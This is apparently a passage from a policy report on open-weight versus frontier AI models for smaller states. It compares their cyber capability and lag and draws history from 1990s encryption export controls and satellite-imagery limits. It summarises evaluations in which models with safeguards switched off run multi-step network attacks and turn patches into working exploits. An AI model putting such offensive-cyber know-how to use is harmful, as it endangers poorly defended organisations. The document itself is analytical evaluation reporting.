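The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was level with Fable 5, which put it 177 days behind. So within six months of the June order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5, anyone could download two models that matched it on this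 index.

The cybersecurity figure comes from an October 2026 comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score by jointly estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. It then finds when the best closed models had the same score as the best open-weight model at the time of the comparison, which was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

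British and American government testers use a similar scale for cyber capability, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds for model B ÷ odds for model A = 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400)

If a model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91% of the tasks.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it will perform on new work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also suspected that benchmarks overstated the abilities of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and guessed that it was six months behind.

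Longer tasks also seem to widen the lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks with many steps. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by nearly seven on the simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag had narrowed.

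### The tests of Kimi K3 and the Astra models

A lag in months doesn't show which tasks the weaker model fails. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the weights. One test gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measured how far it could get towards a working attack. The other had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table gives the results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

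| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to run code of the attacker's choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average, but Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the single success shows only that the model can break into small, weakly defended systems.

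The comparison probably overstates what a foreign customer loses when it is cut off from a hosted model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A security team in Peru might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses its requests.

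By December, frontier models had improved much further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger protection and no planted route. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended.

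Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may reach ability comparable to the OpenAI model's in 2027. That fits a lag of six or seven months, though AISI warned in July that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

### What it takes to run one

Downloading Kimi K3 costs almost nothing, but its weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, so running it takes far more memory than an ordinary server has. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that running it with one common program takes at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and more for heavy use. Mozilla has published a configuration that uses 64 or more chips.

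The table shows the estimated cost of both setups, assuming GB300 chips at $50,000 each, 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a salary of $60,000 per engineer. The larger service has eight staff, including the roughly five needed to keep one engineer on duty at all hours. The smaller one runs during office hours and has two.

| | Smallest setup | Service for many users |
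|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 64 |
| Cost of chips | $400,000 | $3.2 million |
| Power | 16 kilowatts | 128 kilowatts |
| Electricity per year | $11,000 | $90,000 |
| Salaries per year | $120,000 | $480,000 |

Servers, networking and a building would add to the cost, but the University of Cape Town's grant of about $4.2 million would cover the chips for the larger setup, which has less than a thousandth as many chips as a frontier training cluster. Most governments could afford the setup, but finding eight engineers to keep it running may be harder in a country that trains few of them and loses many to better-paid jobs abroad.

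States with less money can run smaller models, but these lag further behind the leading models. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a general index, where the leaders scored in the low sixties. The best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) tested models small enough for a laptop. They handled routine jobs, such as extracting data from sentences, almost perfectly, but often failed at precise work, such as reading small text in screenshots.

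A government can also pay a company to host an open-weight model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A government that uses a host still depends on a supplier, but if one host cuts it off, another can offer the same model.

### Which tasks a trailing model covers

Drones need the least computing power. Their vision software runs on a small chip inside the aircraft and has to recognise a target and steer towards it, often after jamming has cut the radio link to the pilot. In a 2025 study of autonomous warfare in Ukraine, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are field estimates, not results of a controlled trial.

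Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of the kind that can run such software, costs about $250 and uses at most 25 watts. It performs about 33 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 270, while the main chip controls begin at 4,800. A ban on frontier chips or hosted models would therefore do little to stop a state from building these drones. The state would more likely run short of combat footage for training the software, or of engineers who can make it work in bad weather.

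Intelligence analysis takes more compute but suits open-weight models well. Agencies collect far more messages, images and documents than their staff can read, and a model can translate, sort and summarise them. Processing a million messages a day, at 200 tokens each, would take 200 million tokens, twice the limit for one of AISI's simulated attacks, and might cost on the order of $100 a day. Agencies may also prefer open-weight models to better hosted ones because they can keep secret material on their own machines.

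For example, Recorded Future, an American company that studies security threats, concluded in *Artificial Eyes* (2025) that China's armed forces had probably adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. But models that trail the best ones will make more mistakes on difficult judgements, such as whether scattered purchases point to a weapons programme.

Most of the reading and sorting in routine cyber defence does not need a frontier model either, as Woodward and Rogoyski observed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. Hugging Face has far more AI engineers than a typical ministry, so its experience is weak evidence for what a poorer state could do. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects,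 predicts that companies will adopt open models mainly for this sort of repetitive work.

A lag does the most harm in the search for unknown software flaws. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent as preparation time for defenders. If a hosted frontier model can find a flaw in a country's tax software in January and open-weight models can find it in July, a government with frontier access has six months to repair the flaw before criminals with open-weight models can discover it. A government without access can start looking only in July, when the criminals can too, and may already have faced attackers who stole access to the better model.

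The test of Kimi K3 suggests that limits on Anthropic's Mythos still matter. The leading American models could take over the browser in about half of the cases, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any. A month before the test, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up so far that these limits no longer mattered much. Limits on hosted models still delay foreign defenders by several months, although fixes found by partners in Project Glasswing also protect anyone using the same software.

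### Better attackers and unchanged defenders

Open-weight models are available to criminals as well as to government ministries. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this hurts poorly resourced organisations most. These organisations depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Many have escaped serious attacks because they were not worth an attacker's time. AI lowers the cost of each attack, so more of them become worthwhile targets, and it shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. The organisations' defences do not improve at the same rate, because they lack the staff to fix the flaws that AI tools find.

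Murphy and Stone write about companies, but their argument applies equally to ministries and hospitals in poor states. Evidence from October 2026 supports their point about timing. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. An organisation that installs updates a month late gives attackers another month to use such attacks against it.

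Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that familiar precautions still work. After the Astra tests, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the tools and standards needed for protection "already exist". According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the centre's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services.

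Basic precautions would block many attacks, and they don't require a frontier model. But they would not necessarily have stopped the full 88% of incidents, because an attack on a public-facing application may use a flaw that nobody has yet repaired, and AI is getting better at finding such flaws.

However, they require people. Haigh also advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, which a hospital with one IT technician cannot do. Money alone does not guarantee security either. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. For a poor state, hiring and training technicians would probably prevent more damage than moving from an open-weight model to a hosted one.

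### How the fallback could fail

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and many national models now depend on them. The technology newsletter Technically cites a finding that 70% of developers who adapted existing models between late 2023 and March 2026 started from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. In late 2025, Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, used Qwen to build a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages. The Japanese company Rakuten adapted a DeepSeek model to make Rakuten AI 3.0, which it released in March 2026 with support from a government programme.

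An adapted model can serve local languages better than its base model. But it gets most of its general ability from the base, and improves much more slowly if new versions of the base are no longer available. South Korea has tried to avoid this dependence. In January 2026 its government eliminated the internet company Naver from a national model competition because Naver had used trained weights from Qwen for part of its entry.

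The Chinese government has reasons to let companies keep releasing open-weight models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. But the government also has the legal means to stop the releases. Its list of technologies that need an export licence has included recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave it a say in the sale of TikTok, and officials could add model weights. Companies might also keep their weights private to earn more from hosted services.

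The United States could restrict Chinese models too. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Such a law would not bind foreign governments such as Indonesia's, but it might lead American cloud companies to stop hosting Chinese models for foreign customers. The US government could also ask a state to give up Chinese models in return for chips, as it asked the United Arab Emirates to remove Huawei equipment.

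A state that lost access to new Chinese models could keep using the copies it had already downloaded or switch to Ergo, which would raise its general lag behind the frontier from about three months to six at December 2026 levels. The loss would be larger if American companies also stopped releasing weights. A state left with a fixed model would fall another year behind the frontier every year, although it could still use the model for the tasks the model could already do.

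American chip controls may weaken open-weight models as a fallback, even without any rule on models. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it can get fewer advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. American developers are also making it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months. If so, November's limit on renting chips to Chinese companies would also leave a user in Kenya with a weaker model, even though Kenya is not among the five countries the rule singled out.

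Every open-weight model also needs chips to run on, and most smaller states import those chips from American suppliers. A Malaysian company now needs a licence even for the eight GB300s in the smallest setup. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are an alternative, but in May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies worldwide that using them could break US export rules. A state can protect itself for a time by buying chips early. But the best open-weight models have been getting larger, and a server that can run Kimi K3 may not have enough memory for the best one of 2028.

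## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Until 2000 the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. People in smaller states needed encryption for banking, email and diplomacy, and many of them used American software. Strong encryption spread anyway, but many foreign users spent years with weak versions. After the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, several writers argued that the new restriction would fail as the old one had, but this history only partly supports their argument.

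### Munitions and 40-bit keys

The US Munitions List covered encryption products alongside fighter aircraft and artillery. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the list included products with keys longer than 40 bits, and the State Department controlled their export. A key is a string of bits (binary digits), and a longer one is harder to guess. Under a 1992 arrangement with the software industry, officials quickly approved exports of products that used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. Companies such as Netscape therefore offered a browser with weaker encryption abroad than in the United States.

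The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an American scientific advisory body, reports that officials wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let them monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to intercept less in the long run.

### What 40, 56 and 128 bits mean

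A cipher with an *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible keys. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right one halfway through:

average search time = 2^(*n* − 1) ÷ keys tested per second

In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez recovered the 40-bit key to a test message encrypted at the strength Netscape was allowed to export. The search took eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

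In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The key was for DES, a cipher that the US government had made its standard in 1977. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, and the group was lucky to find the right one after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. The table applies this speed to all three key lengths, which is only approximate because some ciphers take longer to test than others.

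| Key length | Possible keys | Average time to find one key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.6 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^19 years |

An eavesdropper with this machine could have read about 14,000 messages a day if each had its own 40-bit key. With 56-bit keys, the eavesdropper could have read only about 80 a year and would have had to choose targets carefully. With 128-bit keys, a billion machines, each a thousand times faster, would still have needed about 60 million years to read one message.

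Many governments could have afforded the $250,000 machine, so a smaller state that used exported American software was exposed to its neighbours as well as to American intelligence.

### How the controls ended

The controls applied to encryption products and code, but the underlying mathematics was public. The US government had itself published DES, and researchers in Switzerland published IDEA, a cipher with 128-bit keys, in the early 1990s. A competent programmer anywhere could write encryption software from the published descriptions.

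In 1991 the American engineer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a reader in another country could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Foster's *The Gutenberg Loophole* explains that the rules restricted software exports, but the First Amendment protected books.

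Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996. They gave no reason, and no court ruled on the book, although Foster credits it with establishing that the constitution protects code as speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought that question to court when he sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that source code could be protected speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

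Industry pushed for looser controls because it was losing sales. In 1998 a government advisory group said that business customers would not buy software without encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, committees in both houses of Congress reported bills on the subject in 1999, but the bills went no further.

The US government relaxed its controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved responsibility for civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. American officials hoped that police and intelligence agencies would use key recovery to read encrypted data.

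The US government also sought support abroad. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and related technology, agreed to control strong encryption but not products with shorter keys.

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department published rules that allowed most commercial exports of strong encryption. The department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) shows that officials still reviewed products before sale and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. A private bank in Nairobi could therefore face fewer obstacles to buying some American products than the Kenyan government did. Later in 2000 the European Union abolished controls on encryption trade between its members. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes how the United States then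 relaxed its rules for the EU's 15 members and several other Western countries.

### Foreign products in 1999

By the time the controls ended, companies in many countries were selling alternatives. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted encryption products made outside the United States and compared the totals with those of an earlier survey.

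| Outside the United States | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |

At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones.

Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates, an American security software company. Some of the growth also came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996. Even so, the products counted in the survey existed and were available to buy.

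Eight countries made almost three-quarters of the encryption products developed outside the United States: the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. India, Argentina, Turkey and Estonia also made some, but South Africa was the only African producer identified. Poorer states could obtain these products through distributors or over the internet. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls receiving a CD of the free operating system OpenBSD in Sri Lanka in the early 2000s. It contained strong encryption code written in Germany, which American export rules did not cover.

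Some foreign companies used the controls as a selling point. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market. Cybernetica in Estonia advertised long keys and "no backdoors", and the British company JCP told customers that an amateur had broken American export-strength encryption in 56 hours.

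In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned the Central Vigilance Commission, an Indian anti-corruption body, that exported American security products were too weak to rely on. The commission replied that it might require financial institutions to buy Indian security software.

Many of these commercial gains did not last. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended, and that American companies then won the market back. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, though probably more because of the dot-com collapse than the rule change.

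When the US government invited designs for a cipher to replace DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Belgium already had strong research groups, so export controls did not create the expertise behind Rijndael. The open competition also gave smaller states a free cipher that experts around the world had tried to break.

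### South Korea's SEED cipher

The South Korean government wanted secure online commerce, but the browsers available outside the United States had only 40-bit, and later 56-bit, keys (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011, *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*). It therefore funded SEED, a national cipher with 128-bit keys. A presentation published by IPA, Japan's information technology promotion agency, dates the work from September 1997 to December 1998.

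The South Korean government launched an internet banking system in 1999, and 20 banks were using it by the end of 2000. SEED worked as a way around the American limit. The Internet Society's *The SEED Encryption Algorithm* (2005) reports that most of the country's security systems had adopted it.

No standard browser supported the SEED cipher, so South Korean banks had to give each customer an extra program. They built these programs with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. Websites and security companies then designed their products for Internet Explorer, and its share of South Korean browsing rose above 90%. In 2010, South Koreans still could not bank online with their smartphones.

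Kim and colleagues surveyed 401 volunteers. Of the 80 who had used both South Korean and foreign online banks, 70% preferred the foreign services, mostly because they were simpler or followed web standards. In a second survey, 84% of the participants had seen a security program fail to install. These volunteers were younger and more comfortable with technology than most customers, so the exact percentages may not apply to the whole country. Logging in to a South Korean bank required six to seven times as many data packets as logging in to a British one.

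The extra programs did not make banking much safer either. Nearly all users kept their private keys on an ordinary disk or memory stick, where malicious software could steal them. In one case described by Kim and colleagues, thieves recorded account owners' passwords and then took 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts.

The United States relaxed its controls about a year after South Korea finished SEED, but South Korea kept using the system for much longer. Its approved digital certificates kept their special legal status until the government abolished it in December 2020. South Korea built SEED because of the American controls, but it stayed locked in mostly because of its own regulations. Germany faced the same limit on browsers, but its banks could buy an add-on from Brokat and drop it when stronger browsers arrived.

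South Korea could do this because it had cryptographers, a capable government agency and a large banking market. A poorer state would have found it hard to develop a cipher in 16 months, or to persuade every bank to support it.

### Crypto AG

Governments usually protected their most secret messages with dedicated encryption machines rather than web browsers. They often bought these machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The CIA remained an owner until 2018.

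Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries over several decades, including Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina. It rigged many of them so that American and German intelligence agencies could quickly break the codes. In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read came from these machines. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's messages.

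Most buyers had no way to tell a rigged machine from a good one. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, but soon resumed buying from the company.

Although this was not an export control, it makes the 1999 survey less reassuring for smaller states. Switzerland was the fifth-largest foreign producer, and the survey could not establish which products had hidden weaknesses. A state that switched from American to Swiss suppliers to escape the controls might have bought equipment whose messages American intelligence could read even more easily. To know whether the equipment was secure, the state needed its own experts or a published cipher that independent experts had examined.

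### Failure or delay

Most accounts treat the controls as a failure. Skilled foreigners could still get strong encryption by downloading PGP or writing their own programs. While the controls were still in place, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe, 1998) argued that foreign products already matched American ones. If the aim was to stop criminals and hostile governments from using strong encryption, these alternatives are good evidence that the controls failed.

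The National Research Council described the aim of the export controls as delay, and there is evidence that they caused some. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American companies still dominated the world software market, but that the controls might have discouraged them from adding stronger security to ordinary software. Both agencies had an interest in defending the policy, but its critics also thought the controls had a large effect. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by an international civil liberties campaign, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption.

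The number of encryption products for sale is a poor measure of how many people used them, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. Netscape introduced browser encryption around the end of 1994, and American companies could not freely export 128-bit versions until 2000, so an ordinary foreign user might have waited about five years for 128-bit encryption. The US government made exceptions for some foreign banks from 1997, which shortened the wait for their customers.

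The added gap was therefore close to zero for a German bank that bought from Brokat, and up to about five years for a small company in Peru that relied on an American browser and had nobody to look for stronger encryption. The benefit of the delay to the United States is much harder to estimate, because intelligence agencies keep secret how much they learned from weakly encrypted messages.

The controls also left weaknesses that long outlasted them. Many websites and browsers kept supporting export-grade encryption so that they could communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who intercepted a connection could trick some of these websites and browsers into using it. One such attack, FREAK, exploited the old 512-bit limit on keys for RSA, a different kind of cipher that needs much longer keys for the same protection. The researchers broke a 512-bit key in about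 seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. American websites and users were vulnerable as well as foreign ones.

### The comparison in 2026

Opponents of the June 2026 order cited the encryption controls as a warning. *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, from ISACA, an association of IT security professionals, argues that governments cannot control exports of mathematics once researchers have published it and competitors can rebuild it. Weeraman writes that the 1990s controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that controls on software and data in general have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

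Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment can work because few companies make these products and they are hard to smuggle in bulk, whereas a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. That is true of open-weight models and stolen weights, but the June order applied to hosted models, which people use without receiving the model file.

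The Solicitors Journal (2026), a British legal magazine, also notes that PGP users had their own copies of the software, while users of a hosted model have no copy of the model. It adds that most frontier models, unlike encryption software, need data-centre hardware, but predicts that both differences will shrink as open-weight models improve.

Cody's best evidence is that the June order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar cybersecurity abilities. GPT-5.5 had completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often. Foreign users therefore had a substitute immediately, as they had in the 1990s. But GPT-5.5 was also American, so the US government could have restricted it in the same way, which it could not do with a cipher written in Germany.

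The writers also disagree about the law. The New Indian Express' *Holding Fable embargo as mirror* uses the Bernstein case to argue that an AI model's answers, like source code, are closer to speech than to goods. Hoefer says the policy debates after the encryption lawsuits established that governments can control intangible code. Because the appeal court withdrew its Bernstein opinion and the government kept some encryption rules after 2000, the case gives opponents of the June order less support than they often suggest.

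The Indian article also warns against expecting a ban to create a domestic industry, because restriction builds capability only where a country already has foundations such as reliable power, investment and skilled people. It notes that India spends less than 0.7% of its economic output on research and development, compared with nearly 5% in South Korea.

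## Limits on satellite imagery

Companies now sell the kind of satellite images that only a few great powers could once obtain. The United States has limited these sales since the 1990s, but foreign competition weakened most of the permanent limits, much as it had with encryption. A state that buys images still depends on its supplier for every new one, and in 2025 and 2026 the United States cut off or slowed the supply at short notice.

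### What an image shows

Analysts describe how sharp an image is by its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller distance means a sharper image. Pixels are square, so halving the distance puts four times as many of them on an object:

pixels on an object = area of the object ÷ (ground sample distance)²

| Ground sample distance | Car (4.5 × 1.8 m) | House (10 × 10 m) | Factory hall (100 × 50 m) |
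|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Less than 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 m | 2 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 1 m | 8 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 40 cm | 51 | 625 | 31,250 |
| 30 cm | 90 | 1,100 | 56,000 |

At a resolution of 10 metres per pixel, a house is a single pixel and a car is too small to see, but fields, rivers, runways and burnt forests are easy to see. The European Union provides these images free from its Sentinel-2 satellites, and Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) lists monitoring soil, vegetation, water and disasters among their uses. At 1 metre, an analyst can count the vehicles in a car park and see that a building has lost its roof. At 30 centimetres, the analyst can tell a car from a lorry and often identify a type of aircraft, but a person is only a pixel or two.

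Images of moving targets such as convoys are out of date within hours, so timing matters as much as sharpness. Images of fixed sites such as refineries stay useful for months. In early 2025 the American company Maxar, since renamed Vantor, could photograph important places every three to four hours, according to the Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* (2025). Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud.

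### Licences and shutter control

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, an American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate a private imaging satellite. The department's ocean and weather agency, NOAA, issues the licences and can attach conditions, such as a limit on resolution.

The government can also order companies to temporarily stop collecting or selling images of an area. The order is officially a limited-operations directive but is usually called shutter control. Under eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the Secretary of Commerce issues the order after the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decides that national security, foreign policy or an international obligation requires it.

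One standard licence condition favours smaller states. On request, a licensed company must offer any government the images it has collected of that government's territory, on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it. The condition therefore entitles Kenya to request images of its own territory, but not of Somalia.

Industry sources told Breaking Defense that the US government had never used shutter control to block sales of imagery abroad (*NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery*, 2025). The government has blocked such sales by other means.

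### The Afghanistan purchase of 2001

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the American company Space Imaging was selling images with a resolution of 1 metre from its Ikonos satellite. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to everything the satellite collected over the war zone. Aviation Week's *SHUTTER CONTROL* gives the price as $1,912,500 a month, and according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, the agency also paid $20 for each square kilometre of imagery it took. At that rate, one complete picture of Afghanistan would have cost about $13 million.

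The company could not sell or show the images to anyone else, so neither neighbouring governments nor newspapers could get them. UPI (2001) called the arrangement "checkbook shutter control" and reported that it had been extended until at least 5 January 2002. This brought its total length to three months and its cost to about $5.7 million, excluding the charge per square kilometre.

By buying the images, the government avoided a court case over shutter control, which news organisations regarded as unconstitutional censorship. According to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, one broadcasters' association had promised to sue the first time the government used it.

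The motive for the purchase is somewhat disputed. The Guardian, as summarised by SpaceDaily, dated the decision to 11 October, after reports of heavy civilian casualties near Jalalabad. But Lumpkin (2001), in *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*, reported that the contract began on 7 October, the first day of the bombing, so the casualty reports probably did not prompt it. Either way, one likely purpose was to keep the images from everyone else. The purchase achieved this because it covered all the high-quality images of Afghanistan then on the market, according to The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky*.

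### Foreign suppliers

The American government never had a monopoly on civilian satellite images. France launched its first SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold 10-metre-resolution images to customers around the world. In 2011 it launched its first Pléiades satellite, which takes images about 20 times as sharp. France could also refuse customers, and during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 SPOT's operator stopped selling images of the region to the public.

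NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) describes how foreign competition undermined American limits on satellite imagery. The limits largely worked at first because American companies were often the only source of the imagery. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, other countries launched or planned more than 250 systems, and by 2020 more than 40 countries besides the United States had remote sensing satellites.

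Radar imagery is the clearest example of American limits sending buyers abroad. NOAA allowed American companies to sell radar images no finer than 50 centimetres, while foreign companies were selling them at 24 centimetres. NOAA also conceded that strict American rules had arguably led some companies to set up in other countries.

If NOAA had relaxed a limit only after a foreign competitor passed it, American companies would not have benefited much, because they could at best have matched that competitor.

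### The 2020 reform

NOAA therefore began sorting licences into three tiers based on whether customers could get a satellite's images elsewhere, instead of judging how dangerous the images were. The last column gives the number of licences in March 2024 (NOAA, 2024).

| Tier | Who else offers similar images | Shutter control | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier outside American licensing | No | 73 |
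| 2 | Only other American licensees | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and possibly temporary conditions | 20 |

Temporary conditions last one year, and the Defense or State Department can usually have them extended to three years at most. They were meant to give the armed forces time to adapt to a new kind of image that foreign companies would eventually sell anyway. A satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign competitors catch up. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that 39 temporary conditions expired in July 2023, including all those then in force on one important type of radar.

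More than three-quarters of the licences are exempt from shutter control. That share overstates how much power the government gave up, because a small experimental satellite counts the same as a large commercial one. Tier 3 contains the systems that no competitor can match, and their images would be the hardest for a foreign customer to replace.

### The limit on images of Israel

The reform left one older restriction in place. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, allows American companies to sell images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. The government set the limit at a resolution of 2 metres in 1998. According to Israel Hayom's *'High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel'* (2020), the limit also applied to images of the Palestinian territories.

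In practice, how much protection the law can give depends on what foreign companies sell. The Commerce Department sets the American limit at the resolution they sell "readily and consistently". In 2018 it found too few sharper images on the market, so it kept the limit at 2 metres.

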